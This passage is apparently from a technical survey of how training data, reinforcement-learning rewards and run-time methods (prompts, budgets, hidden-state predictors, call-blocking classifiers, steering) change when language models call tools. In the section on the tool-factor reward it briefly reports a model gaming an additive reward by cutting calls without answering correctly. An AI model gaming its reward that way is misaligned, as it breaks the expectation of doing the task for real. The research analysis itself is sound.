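The result for Qwen3-8B is less convincing. The model's accuracy rose from 26.7% to 33.3% on the 2025 competition but fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on the 2024 one. Each competition has only 30 problems, so these changes amount to a gain of two problems and a loss of three. Zeng and colleagues don't report recall on problems that needed the tool, so we can't tell from the fall in calls whether the 8B model now fails to call it on some of them.

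### Better judgement or just fewer calls

Training can make a model call tools less often without making it better at choosing when to call. *DeclineCraft* (2026) found this pattern in a related task, answering questions from retrieved documents. Three small models fine-tuned to decline unanswerable questions did decline more of them, but they also attempted fewer of the answerable ones. One of them, Abstain-R1 3B, correctly declined 87.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly declined the same share but attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones.

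*HobbyLM* also describes calling tools and holding back as competing in a model with 500 million parameters. Model size may partly explain this trade-off, since the 4B model in the experiment by Ross and colleagues lost some calling accuracy and the 8B model lost none. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The largest model in any of these training experiments has 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how much of the trade-off remains in today's leading models.

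Models with similar calling accuracy can differ widely in how often they hold back when no call is needed. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same calling accuracy (54.5% and 55.5%), but Mistral correctly held back on 46.0% of irrelevant requests and Llama on 79.0%. A trainer who tracks only calling accuracy would miss this difference.

### Choices for a trainer

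Most of the mistakes in these experiments can be recognised from the pattern of scores if the trainer tests the model after the last stage of training, both on requests that need a tool and on requests that don't.

| Choice | Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| How many examples have no call | Too few | High recall and very low restraint |
| How to write refusals | Stock phrases, repeated often | The model denies having a tool it was given |
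| Which requests to decline | Tools unrelated to the request | Restraint rises but correct calls fall |
| Which requests to decline | Only requests whose tool is missing | The model still calls tools that nearly fit |
| What preference pairs compare | Mostly calls preferred to refusals | Restraint falls while calling scores hold or rise |
| How to label tool need | The same labels for every model | Some models make fewer calls and lose accuracy |
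| What to train last | Helpfulness data with few calls | Recall drops between the last two stages |
| How to read the outputs | Software that can't parse the model's calls | Restraint near 100% and correct calls near zero |

*Inference for Reasoning Models* gives an example of the parsing mistake. One model wrote its calls in a format that the scoring software couldn't read, so it appeared to correctly avoid calling tools 97.5% of the time but write correct calls only 10.5% of the time. Retraining such a model to call tools more often would address a problem it doesn't have.

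## How reinforcement learning rewards change the rate of calling

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own scored attempts, so the reward formula largely determines whether tool calls become more or less common. Most of the experiments below use group-relative training, in which the model attempts each question several times. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The best-known version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

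### Eight attempts at one question

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times. Four attempts call a tool, and all four are right. The other four answer directly, and three of them are right. An outcome-only reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the group's average is 0.875. Each attempt with a call scores 0.125 above the group's average. The direct answers average 0.75, which is 0.125 below it. Training therefore makes calls more common on this question.

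The table shows what happens when the trainer subtracts a penalty for each call.

| Penalty per call | Score with a call | Average score without | With a call, relative to the group | Without, relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.75 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.025 | +0.025 |

A penalty of 0.25 equals the accuracy gap, so training favours neither calling nor answering directly. At 0.30, training favours direct answers, although only 75% of them are right. As in the earlier rule for a single request, with *L* = 1, training favours a call when the accuracy gap, *q* − *p*, is larger than the penalty.

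If all eight attempts are right, an outcome-only reward gives each of them 1. Training then doesn't reduce the needless calls, because there is no difference in reward to learn from.

Even a tiny penalty on calls can change this a lot, because GRPO divides each score's difference from the group's mean by the group's standard deviation. If all eight attempts are right and four of them include a call, a penalty of 0.05 gives scores of 0.95 and 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.025. The attempts with calls then get −1 and the others +1, and a penalty of 0.01 would give the same result. In the mixed group from the table, the standard deviation with a 0.05 penalty is about 0.32, so the attempts with calls get about +0.31. Training therefore discourages needless calls on the easy question about three times as strongly as it encourages useful calls on the harder one.

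That is fine if the model can tell easy questions from hard ones. Otherwise, training on the easy questions will also lower its call rate on the hard ones.

### Why some calls survive training

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, put the first part of this into an equation. For a single question, write *I* for the share of attempts that call a tool, *C* for the accuracy of those attempts and *D* for the accuracy of the rest. Under an idealised form of outcome-only training, *I* changes at the rate

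d*I*/d*t* = *I*(1 − *I*)(*C* − *D*)

The average score of all attempts is *IC* + (1 − *I*)*D*, so attempts with calls score (1 − *I*)(*C* − *D*) above average. In the example, that is 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125. Multiplying this difference by *I* gives the change in the share of attempts with calls. Calls become more common if they score higher than direct answers and less common if they score lower. A penalty *c* on attempts with one call would change the last factor to *C* − *D* − *c*.

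The factor *I*(1 − *I*) is close to zero when the model almost never calls, so a model that starts out that way learns very slowly that a tool would have helped.

Hu and colleagues prepared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, and gave them tools for zooming in and running Python. They first trained each version on 2,000 worked examples, 500 of which used no tools. The other 1,500 each contained one tool call for the first version, two or three for the second, and at least four for the third. All three versions then went through the same outcome-only reinforcement learning. The table shows each version's accuracy over five benchmarks, in percent, and the share of questions on which it called a tool.

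| Calls per tool-using example | Stage | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy without tools | Questions with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Before | 59.3 | 59.7 | 67.7% |
| One | After | 67.7 | 67.7 | 75.0% |
| Two or three | Before | 47.4 | 62.1 | 58.5% |
| Two or three | After | 67.7 | 70.6 | 20.8% |
| Four or more | Before | 43.5 | 63.5 | 50.6% |
| Four or more | After | 66.2 | 68.9 | 5.4% |

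The versions ended up with almost the same accuracy with tools but very different call rates. The pattern roughly fits the equation. Before reinforcement learning, tools lowered the second version's accuracy by 15 points and the third's by 20, and both versions' call rates then fell sharply. Tools made almost no difference to the first version's accuracy, and its calls stayed common. It ended up calling a tool on three-quarters of the questions, for an accuracy gain of 0.02 points.

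None of these models became good at choosing when to call a tool. Even the model that called tools on only 5.4% of questions scored 2.7 points lower with tools than without them.

The examples with many calls contained little reasoning before each call (161 tokens on average, compared with 623 in the one-call set). Hu and colleagues suspected this was the problem. From the set with four or more calls, they kept the 320 tool-using examples with the longest average reasoning before a call. They repeated these examples to keep the total amount of training about the same. After reinforcement learning, accuracy with tools was 69.8% instead of 66.2%, and tools now added 1.2 points. A random selection matched for source, tool, length and number of calls reached 68.4%, so more than half of the improvement may have come from the mix of examples.

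The filtered examples seem to have taught the model more about how to use a tool than about when to call one. The share of successful Python results that it used correctly rose on two mathematics benchmarks, from 59% to 84% on the first and from 42% to 71% on the second. Its choice of when to call didn't clearly improve. GPT-6.1-Sol, acting as a judge, found that the share of justified first calls rose from 18% to 44% on the first benchmark but fell from 63% to 47% on the second.

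### A small penalty on right answers

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* tests how an outcome-only reward changes the number of calls models make to a Python interpreter when solving mathematics problems. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and counted their calls on competition problems during training. The 7-billion-parameter model's calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem.

The paper's introduction reports a 65% growth in calls, which doesn't match that curve's rise from 2.2 to 6.8. The same figure appears later for a different comparison, between models trained with reinforcement learning (1.42 calls per simple problem) and ordinary open models (0.86). The curve is better evidence because it follows one model through training.

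Some of the extra calls may have been useful, since the models were also solving more problems. To set a ceiling on reasonable use, Zeng and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts per problem from each model before reinforcement learning and recorded the most calls in any correct attempt. After training, the models made more calls than the average of these maximums. This suggests waste, although the ceiling is a poor guide to reasonable use on problems the models could never solve before training.

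They then continued training with a balanced reward. A wrong answer scores −1, and a right answer scores 1 minus 0.05 for each call, up to 16 calls. The penalty for calling is mild. A right answer with 16 calls still scores 0.2, and if the model has a 90% chance of being right without a call, a single call increases its expected score if it raises that chance above about 92.3%.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with calls per problem in brackets.

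| Model and reward | School problems | 2024 competition | 2025 competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, outcome-only | 92.3 (2.2) | 40.0 (4.5) | 23.3 (8.6) |
| 7B, balanced | 92.4 (0.3) | 35.8 (2.3) | 24.2 (2.5) |
| 32B, outcome-only | 94.1 (0.5) | 56.9 (3.2) | 54.7 (4.1) |
| 32B, balanced | 94.9 (0.1) | 59.2 (1.5) | 53.3 (1.7) |

Zeng and colleagues report that calls fell by an average of 66.7% for the 7B model and 60.7% for the 32B model. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the 7B model and rose by 0.6 points for the 32B model. The largest single drop in accuracy was 4.2 points on the 2024 competition, or just over one problem out of 30.

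Both models seem to have cut calls selectively. The 7B model made 86% fewer calls on school problems, which it nearly always solved, and 49% and 71% fewer on the two competitions. The 32B model made 80%, 53% and 59% fewer. But these figures compare whole benchmarks, and longer problems naturally take more calls. They don't show whether, within a competition, the models dropped the calls they didn't need.

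The 32B model was somewhat selective even without the penalty. Its outcome-only version made half as many calls as the original Qwen model on school problems and two to three times as many on competition problems, so an outcome-only reward doesn't always lead to more calls on easy problems.

The headline cuts in calls are also less certain than they appear. In a separate test of the balanced reward with different group sizes and sampling temperatures, the 7B model still averaged between 4.7 and 5.1 calls, a reduction of 8% at most. One of those runs used 32 attempts per question, like the main experiment. The paper doesn't explain the difference in results.

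### Multiplying the reward by a tool factor

A year earlier, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, had tried a stronger incentive. They multiply the score for a right answer by a factor that shrinks with the number of calls *m*:

reward = correctness × cos(*m*π / (2*m* + *c*))

Correctness is scored as 1 or 0, and *c* sets how quickly the factor falls. In the search experiments, *c* is 4, which was also the maximum number of searches. A right answer earns a reward of 1 with no search, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two, 0.59 with three and 0.5 with four.

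Wang and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer by a reward for making fewer calls, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however few calls the model made. When they added the two rewards instead, the model got higher rewards by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

This formula goes with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that doesn't compare a group of attempts. With GRPO, they first find *n*, the fewest calls that any right attempt at the question has needed so far. If *n* is zero, the same cosine applies. Otherwise the factor is

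sin(π*m* / (*m* + *n*))

which equals 1 when *m* = *n* and falls on either side. If the best right attempt used one search, for example, a right answer with two earns 0.87 and one with three earns 0.71. The target adapts to both the question and the model, which a fixed penalty doesn't do.

A weakness of this reward is that a single lucky guess without a search sets *n* to zero for that question, because *n* is the lowest number of searches in any correct answer seen during training. From then on, the reward treats every search for that question as unnecessary.

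The first call also carries a large penalty. If a model has an 80% chance of being right without searching and a 90% chance after one search, its expected reward is 0.80 without the search and 0.78 with it. Training would therefore push the model to skip the search, giving up ten percentage points of accuracy to avoid one call. Under Zeng and colleagues' reward, searching would clearly score higher.

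The table compares this reward with outcome-only training (a method called Search-R1) on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model and algorithm | Accuracy, outcome-only | Accuracy, tool factor | Searches, outcome-only | Searches, tool factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 40.3 | 35.5 | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 3B, GRPO | 40.4 | 44.4 | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| 7B, PPO | 44.9 | 44.6 | 3.28 | 1.04 |
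| 7B, GRPO | 39.9 | 44.4 | 1.70 | 0.99 |

The reduction of up to 68.3% in the paper's abstract comes from the 7B model trained with PPO. That model started from an unusually high number of searches and lost almost no accuracy. The 3B model lost 4.8 points of accuracy with PPO. Both models gained accuracy with GRPO.

All four ended at about one search per question. They probably stopped repeating searches, but there is little sign that they learned which questions need none. Removing repeated searches is still useful, but a model that searches once for every question has no restraint in the sense used here. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to call tools only when necessary, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

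Searching seems more selective on other question sets. On TriviaQA, the 7B model trained with GRPO averaged 0.43 searches per question, so it must have answered at least 57% of the questions without searching. Its accuracy was 59.7%, compared with 57.8% for outcome-only training. On 2Wiki, where questions combine facts from several articles, its average fell from 2.52 searches to 0.94 and its accuracy fell from 34.0% to 31.1%, so it may have started to skip searches it needed.

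Later papers disagree about how much this kind of reward lowers accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026), which adjusts training to a problem's difficulty, criticises the tool factor for a 14.2% drop in accuracy. That matches the relative fall from 23.3% to 20.0% that Wang and colleagues report for a small mathematics model, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem competition. *AdaTIR* reports 44.4% fewer calls and a gain of 6.6 points, or two problems, on the same competition. Neither change in accuracy is strong evidence, because each comes from so few problems. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns more generally that aggressive penalties can make training unstable and lower final performance.

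*CARE-PO* (2026) makes two other criticisms. The target *n* comes from the model's own attempts, so it shifts as the model changes. Training also yields only one balance between accuracy and the number of calls, so a developer who wants a different balance has to train the model again.

### Paying a model to call

Some trainers worry instead that a model will ignore a useful tool, so they reward it for calling. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested this with a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with the tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had.

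They tested each model with and without the tool throughout training and sorted the differences into four groups. A call can fix an answer that was wrong without the tool, or spoil one that was right. The same two changes can happen when the tool is available but the model doesn't call it. The earlier experiments on needless calls mostly didn't separate these effects.

With an outcome-only reward, training mainly made calls less harmful. The share of answers that the model would have got right without the tool but that a call made wrong fell from 40% to 4% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 16% to 7% for Qwen3-VL. The share of wrong answers that a call fixed barely improved for Qwen2.5-VL (10% to 13%) and fell for Qwen3-VL (41% to 37%). This is partly because the questions a model still gets wrong as it improves are harder. On the questions that each model failed at the start, calls fixed more answers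 as training went on.

Most of the gain in accuracy depended little on the tool. Qwen2.5-VL improved by 23 points with the tool and 15 without it, and Qwen3-VL improved by 13 with it and 16 without it.

Missed calls were still common after training. Ma and colleagues looked at 370 cases that Qwen2.5-VL failed both before and after training, with or without the tool. The model hadn't called the tool in 271 of them. They checked 100 of those 271 by hand and judged that it should have called the tool in 82. An outcome-only reward can therefore leave a model calling too little as well as too much.

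They then added a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that included a tool call. If a model is right 95% of the time without the tool and 90% with it, the expected reward is 0.95 without a call and 0.99 with one, so training favours calling the tool even though it makes a correct answer less likely.

The bonus made Qwen2.5-VL call the tool more often, whether or not it could already answer the question. Calls fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones, so the bonus changed how often the model called the tool much more than how well it chose when to call. The bonus made little difference to Qwen3-VL, which could already use the tool. When Ma and colleagues instead removed the tool during training, Qwen2.5-VL almost stopped calling it in later tests, which reduced the harm from calls only because there were so few.

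### Scoring each call

A trainer can also score the calls themselves. In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a stronger model list the pieces of outside evidence needed to answer each training question. A second model then checks every attempt. It gives credit when a call seeks a listed piece of evidence and when the model being trained extracts that evidence from the result. It deducts points for calls that match nothing on the list and for repeated calls for the same piece. The trainer adds this score to the reward for a correct answer.

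Two attempts with the same right answer can thus get different scores because one of them included unhelpful steps. An attempt can also earn credit for a useful search even if its final answer is wrong, which none of the rewards above allows.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3% over seven image benchmarks, against 68.3% for the best comparable model. It led by 2.4 points on the four benchmarks that depend on search and by 1.5 on the three that depend on visual detail. The finished systems differ in more than their rewards, so the rewards may not explain the whole lead.

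The method rewards selectivity more directly than a penalty on every call does, but it needs a good list of evidence for every question. Its scoring formula also divides by the number of pieces listed, so it doesn't cover questions that need no evidence. A trainer would have to separately handle these questions, which are the ones that test whether the model avoids needless calls.

### Reasoning training and invented calls

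All of these rewards apply when the model has a tool that works. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested how outcome-based training affects a model's replies when it has no suitable tool. They wrote requests for 296 tools and withheld those tools in both versions of the test. The model got no tools in one version and a single irrelevant tool in the other. A language model judged whether each reply invented a tool or misused the one supplied.

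They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on tool-use tasks, once with written reasoning before each call and once without. The last column is the model's average reward on ordinary tool tasks.

| Training | Invented calls, no tools | Invented or unsuitable calls, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| With reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

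The model that reasoned became much better at using tools, and its score on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. But it almost completely stopped holding back from needless calls. A general decline doesn't explain this change, because the model's scores on two tests of following instructions fell by less than three points.

Invented calls also increased when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on school mathematics, with no tools involved. They conclude that the increase comes more from the reasoning step than from reinforcement learning in general. But in the table's comparison, the model that reasoned also learned far more from training, so part of the gap could reflect how much the model changed rather than whether it reasoned.

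Another explanation fits both results. Every school mathematics problem has an answer, and the tool-use tasks seem to have been solvable with the tools supplied. In training like that, declining never earns a reward, so the model loses nothing by making something up. If this is right, the fix would be to include impossible requests and reward the model for saying they are impossible, but the experiments didn't test this.

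The effect is much smaller in some other models. When Qwen3-8B had no tools, turning on reasoning raised its rate of invented calls only from 4.1% to 5.4%, although when it had an irrelevant tool, its rate of unsuitable calls rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. The no-tools requests also asked for the missing tool by name, which probably makes invented calls more likely than an ordinary request would.

The problem was hard to undo. Telling the model not to use tools that weren't provided lowered its rate of calling when it had no tools from 90.2% to 87.5%. Preference training lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the task reward fell from 0.45 to 0.34. This happened even though the preference pairs included cases where the model should call a tool.

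Longer reasoning before a call can accompany better tool use. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that its strongest models reasoned longer and made fewer calls, more than 70% of which succeeded, and the filtered examples in *PRIOR* are consistent with this. But those models had tools that could help. Longer reasoning may well help a model use a suitable tool while making it less likely to notice when it doesn't have one.

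## Adjusting the decision at run time

Many developers use a model through a company's API and can't retrain it. Others can retrain it but may want a different balance between missed and needless calls in each product. Both groups can change how often the model calls tools by rewording its instructions, asking it to reason before it decides, capping the number of calls, or adding a small predictor that steers or blocks calls.

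### Rewording the instructions

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these options on six Qwen and Llama models in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. Their main test has 2,250 tasks in arithmetic, factual lookup and step-by-step procedures such as tracing code. Easy tasks include naming the capital of France, while hard ones include sums in the trillions and questions about invented places, which no model could know about.

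Telling models to use tools only if necessary saved an average of only 0.06 calls per task. Telling them that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly saved 0.46 calls per task but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, or about 18 correct answers lost for every 100 calls saved. By the earlier rule for a single request, this trade is worth making only if a call is more than 0.18 times as bad as a wrong answer.

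The instruction also suppressed needed calls, which lowered accuracy on the hard tasks by 11.1 points. It removed 0.55 calls per easy task and 0.35 per hard one.

The effect also varied between models. Qwen3-14B made 54% fewer calls and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3%, while Llama 3.3 70B made 22% fewer and its accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.2%. Paturi and colleagues' instruction telling models that their tools were optional had similarly uneven effects.

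The wording of a user's request can also affect whether a model calls a tool. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found that the part of the prompt that shows Qwen3-8B how to format a call creates a strong default to call. Without that part, the model almost never called a tool. With the full prompt, changing one verb in the request could stop the call, for example asking the model to "discuss" a function instead of "write" it. They kept only pairs of requests where changing the verb changed the decision, so the experiment doesn't show how often one word has this effect in ordinary use.

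### Asking the model to judge first

A developer can also tell the model to reason about whether it needs a tool before it acts. With an otherwise neutral prompt, this reduced Qwen3-14B's calls from 2,211 to 1,589, while accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 92.0%. Adding it to an instruction to use tools sparingly raised accuracy from 77.3% to 85.5% with about the same number of calls. But the combination still lost about 35 right answers per 100 calls avoided on hard tasks, compared with 7 on easy ones.

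When they reasoned first, both Llama models wrote that they would call a tool but almost never produced a valid call. As a result, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. Because the models failed at writing the call, these drops are little evidence of how well they judge whether a tool is needed. A developer would catch this failure by counting calls.

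Models' reports of whether they need help are unreliable. Wu and colleagues asked models in three ways, without mentioning any tool, whether they knew the answer or needed help. The replies changed with the wording of the question and often disagreed with measured need. GPT-5.5 both overestimated and underestimated its need, and it sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help. Llama 3.2 3B's replies barely predicted whether it then searched.

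GPT-OSS-120B judged well when it needed help and mostly searched when it reported needing it, but it still missed many useful searches. In a repeat of the entity task with Perplexity's search engine, searching improved 173 of the 500 descriptions. The model searched for only 79 of those, and 65 of its 144 searches did not improve the description.

Asking a model about the value of each call can backfire. In *ToolGate*, when an image-reading model had to report whether a tool was worthwhile, its calls rose from 2.73 to 5.88 per task and its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 60.0%.

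### Enforcing a budget

The models in the experiment by Wu and colleagues often exceeded their search budgets and failed to save their searches for the requests that would benefit most. Most of the models did slightly better when the prompt didn't mention cost. The software that runs the tools should therefore count the calls and refuse any beyond the limit.

A hard limit stops runaway searching but doesn't direct searches to the requests that need them. Suppose the software allows only the first 100 searches across 500 requests. A model that searches on nearly every request will use them up on roughly the first 100, whether or not those requests needed a search. The developer needs a way to rank requests by their need for a search.

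### Reading need from internal states

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every piece of text. Sun and colleagues took the hidden states at the end of the prompt (209,920 numbers for Qwen3-14B), before the model had written anything. They had each model try 900 training tasks without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict this label by turning a weighted sum of the numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

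On new tasks, this predictor reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a random task that needs a tool than to a random task that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

If the score is below a chosen threshold, the software begins the model's reply with a sentence saying that the model can solve the task directly. Otherwise, it begins with one saying that the model needs a tool. Raising the threshold therefore reduces the number of calls, although the model continues from that sentence and can still do the opposite. The table compares this method with the instructions, using Qwen3-14B.

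| Method | Accuracy | Calls on 2,250 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 93.7% | 2,211 |
| "Only if necessary" | 93.5% | 2,175 |
| Use sparingly | 77.3% | 1,020 |
| Reason first, neutral prompt | 92.0% | 1,589 |
| Reason first, use sparingly | 85.5% | 1,034 |
| Predictor, threshold 0.3 | 94.1% | 1,509 |
| Predictor, threshold 0.5 | 92.4% | 1,227 |
| Predictor, threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | 907 |
| Predictor, threshold 0.9 | 66.0% | 347 |

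A threshold of 0.3 avoided 32% of the calls without lowering accuracy, while 0.9 lost more than a quarter of the right answers. If the score were an accurate probability that the model would fail without the tool, a developer could calculate the threshold from the earlier rule as 1 − *q* + *c*/*L*. With *q* = 0.9, *c* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, the threshold is 0.15. Sun and colleagues deliberately pull their scores towards 0.5, so it is safer to choose the threshold for those scores by measuring accuracy and the number of calls on a sample of real tasks.

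On average across the six models, a threshold of 0.5 saved 0.48 calls per task and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. It lost about 4 right answers per 100 calls saved, compared with 18 for the instruction to use tools sparingly. The predictor was also more selective, removing 0.66 calls per easy task and 0.24 per hard one.

The average obscures a poor result for Llama 3.1 8B, which often ignored the opening sentence and lost 9.8 points of accuracy while making 36% fewer calls. When told simply to use tools sparingly, the model made 23% fewer calls and its accuracy rose by about 2 points.

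The predictor can also reduce missed calls. On 450 tasks with three dependent steps, Llama 3.3 70B called tools too rarely. With a predictor trained on such tasks and a threshold of 0.3, its calls rose from 985 to 1,789 and its accuracy from 62.4% to 80.3%.

Sun and colleagues conclude that models already carry a signal of when they need tools, but that signal may partly reflect how hard a task looks, as with the classifiers that Cheng and colleagues trained. On Qwen3-4B, a predictor trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones reached 82.2% accuracy with 0.47 calls per task, close to the main predictor's 84.8% with 0.46 calls at the same threshold. The main predictor still worked better than a score based on asking the model whether it could do the task alone. At about 0.76 calls per task, the predictor gave 90.4% accuracy and the score gave 87.1%.

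Predictions are less accurate on other data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained a similar predictor for GPT-OSS and tested it on 1,993 steps from a tool-use dataset. The predictor identified 74% of the steps that needed a tool and 77% of those that didn't. Blocking every call it classified as unnecessary would therefore stop about a quarter of the needed calls.

Sun and colleagues also tried their method on real search questions, after training new predictors on half of each question set. On 250 HotpotQA questions, which combine facts from different articles, Qwen3-4B's searches fell from 802 to 404 and its accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%, a gain of seven questions. But most of the reduction in searches didn't require a predictor, since an instruction saying that tool use was mandatory cut them to 367 and left accuracy at 26.0%.

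### Spending a limited number of calls

Wu and colleagues trained a small neural network on each open model's final-layer hidden state to estimate how much each request needs a tool. When a budget limits the number of calls, their software allows them only for the requests with the highest estimated need. They compared this with granting the model's own calls in order until the budget ran out. The table gives scores on the entity task when the budget covered 20%, 40% or 80% of the requests.

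| Model | 20%, own calls | 20%, estimator | 40%, own calls | 40%, estimator | 80%, own calls | 80%, estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
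| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The estimator usually chose better than the models did, but GPT-OSS-120B beat it when the fewest searches were allowed. Based on the never-search and always-search scores, allocating searches at random under the 40% budget would average about 0.70 over the six models, compared with 0.71 for the models' own calls and 0.74 for the estimator.

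For Mistral, random allocation would have scored 0.73 and 0.75 at the two smaller budgets, the same as the estimator. Mistral never searched when left to choose, so its gain came from searching at all, not from the estimator's ranking. The ranking also requires all the requests in advance. A live product would have to use a threshold instead, because later requests haven't arrived yet.

The estimator hurt performance where the tool itself did. On word problems with large numbers, Mistral scored 0.52 without a calculator and 0.28 when it had to use one. When it could choose, it rarely called the calculator and scored 0.51. The estimator correctly identified many problems that Mistral couldn't solve, but sending them to the calculator lowered the score to 0.48 at the 20% budget and 0.43 at the two larger ones. Five of the six models scored at least as high on these problems when they never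 called the calculator as they did with the estimator at any budget.

A predictor of utility would avoid this, but utility is harder to predict than need because it also depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it. For GPT-OSS-120B on the entity task, AUROC was 0.78 for need and 0.69 for utility, and adding the tool's description to the prompt didn't help (0.67).

### Blocking a proposed call

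*ToolGate* estimates a call's utility from records of what earlier calls achieved. As described earlier, its model's calls fixed an answer (11.8%) only slightly more often than they spoiled one (9.9%). The method puts a small classifier between the model and its tools. The classifier scores each proposed call using the text of the task so far, the call itself, and simple facts such as which tool it is and whether the model has already used it. If the score is too low, the software skips the call and notifies the model, which then carries on.

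For training, the researchers counted a call as worth making only if it turned a wrong answer into a right one and the final answer was also right. This rule misses calls that help only later. Even so, with Qwen3-VL-30B, the classifier cut executed calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per task and token use by a third, while accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.5%. This version was trained on the same benchmarks used to test it. A version trained on other image questions cut calls to 1.00 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 71.2%.

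Cutting calls did little harm to accuracy, partly because the tools were adding so little. With a stricter threshold, the 30-billion-parameter model made only 0.31 calls per task and still scored 71.5%, slightly more than with every call allowed. The classifier is weak, with an AUROC of about 0.67 on held-out parts of its training data, so it could do more harm where calls matter more. The version trained on the test benchmarks lowered a larger model's accuracy by 1.3 points, probably because it skipped useful calls.

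A classifier whose only input was which tool the model had proposed reached 72.1% accuracy with 1.34 calls per task. A developer could therefore start by measuring how often each tool fixes or spoils an answer, then restrict the worst tools.

Blocking a bad call may also work better than warning the model about bad results. When the researchers inserted a false report that a visible object was absent, the model's probability of saying it could see the object fell from 0.99 to 0.14. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised the probability only to 0.46. But blocking can't prevent missed calls, because the classifier acts only after the model proposes a call.

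### Changing the internal state directly

Developers with access to the weights can also alter a hidden state while the model runs. *Agaram 2.5B* tried this on the preview version that searched Wikipedia when users said "hi", using the average difference between hidden states for prompts that needed a tool and prompts that didn't. This difference separated new prompts of the two kinds almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998.

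Subtracting this signal while the model wrote its replies cut needless calls from 176 to 126 on 209 opening messages and kept all 19 needed calls. But the preview already had hand-written rules limiting tool use, and with those in place, subtracting the signal raised the number of usable replies only from 91 to 93 out of 159, so the team didn't deploy it. A signal that separates two kinds of prompt almost perfectly may therefore give only partial control over the calls, and fewer needless calls may not improve the replies much.

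Gong and colleagues had similar trouble in realistic conditions. They used coding requests to compute a difference vector, which they subtracted from Qwen3-8B's hidden state. This stopped every call in simple tests with web search, database queries and email, but only 36.7% of calls in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. It also suppresses needed calls as well as needless ones, so a developer would still need another way to decide when to apply it.

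### Access, data and new tools

| Method | Access it needs | Data it needs | Risk with a new tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, or reasoning first | The prompt | Test tasks to check the effect | The same wording may suppress needed calls |
| Call limit | The software that runs the tools | Call costs and typical usage | The limit may be too low for a tool that takes several calls |
| Predictor of need | Hidden states, and control over how a reply starts | Tasks with known answers, tried without tools | The model may need help that the tool can't give |
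| Classifier that blocks calls | The software that runs the tools | Past calls, with answers checked before and after each | It has no record of how well the tool works |
| Changing hidden states | The model's weights | Prompts that do and don't need a tool | The effect may weaken among many tools |

The predictor of need transfers to some extent. When Sun and colleagues left two of the five task types in a category out of training, results on the whole category stayed about the same. When they applied the predictor to the search questions without retraining it, its AUROC was only 0.68 to 0.80. Retraining requires fairly little labelled data, though, since 90 labelled tasks were enough for an AUROC above 0.81 on all six models in the original test.

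## Deciding when to ask the user

Sometimes neither a model's own knowledge nor its tools can supply the information it needs. If a customer with three open orders writes "cancel my order", no search of the shop's database will show which one the customer means, so the model has to ask or guess.

### Three kinds of missing information

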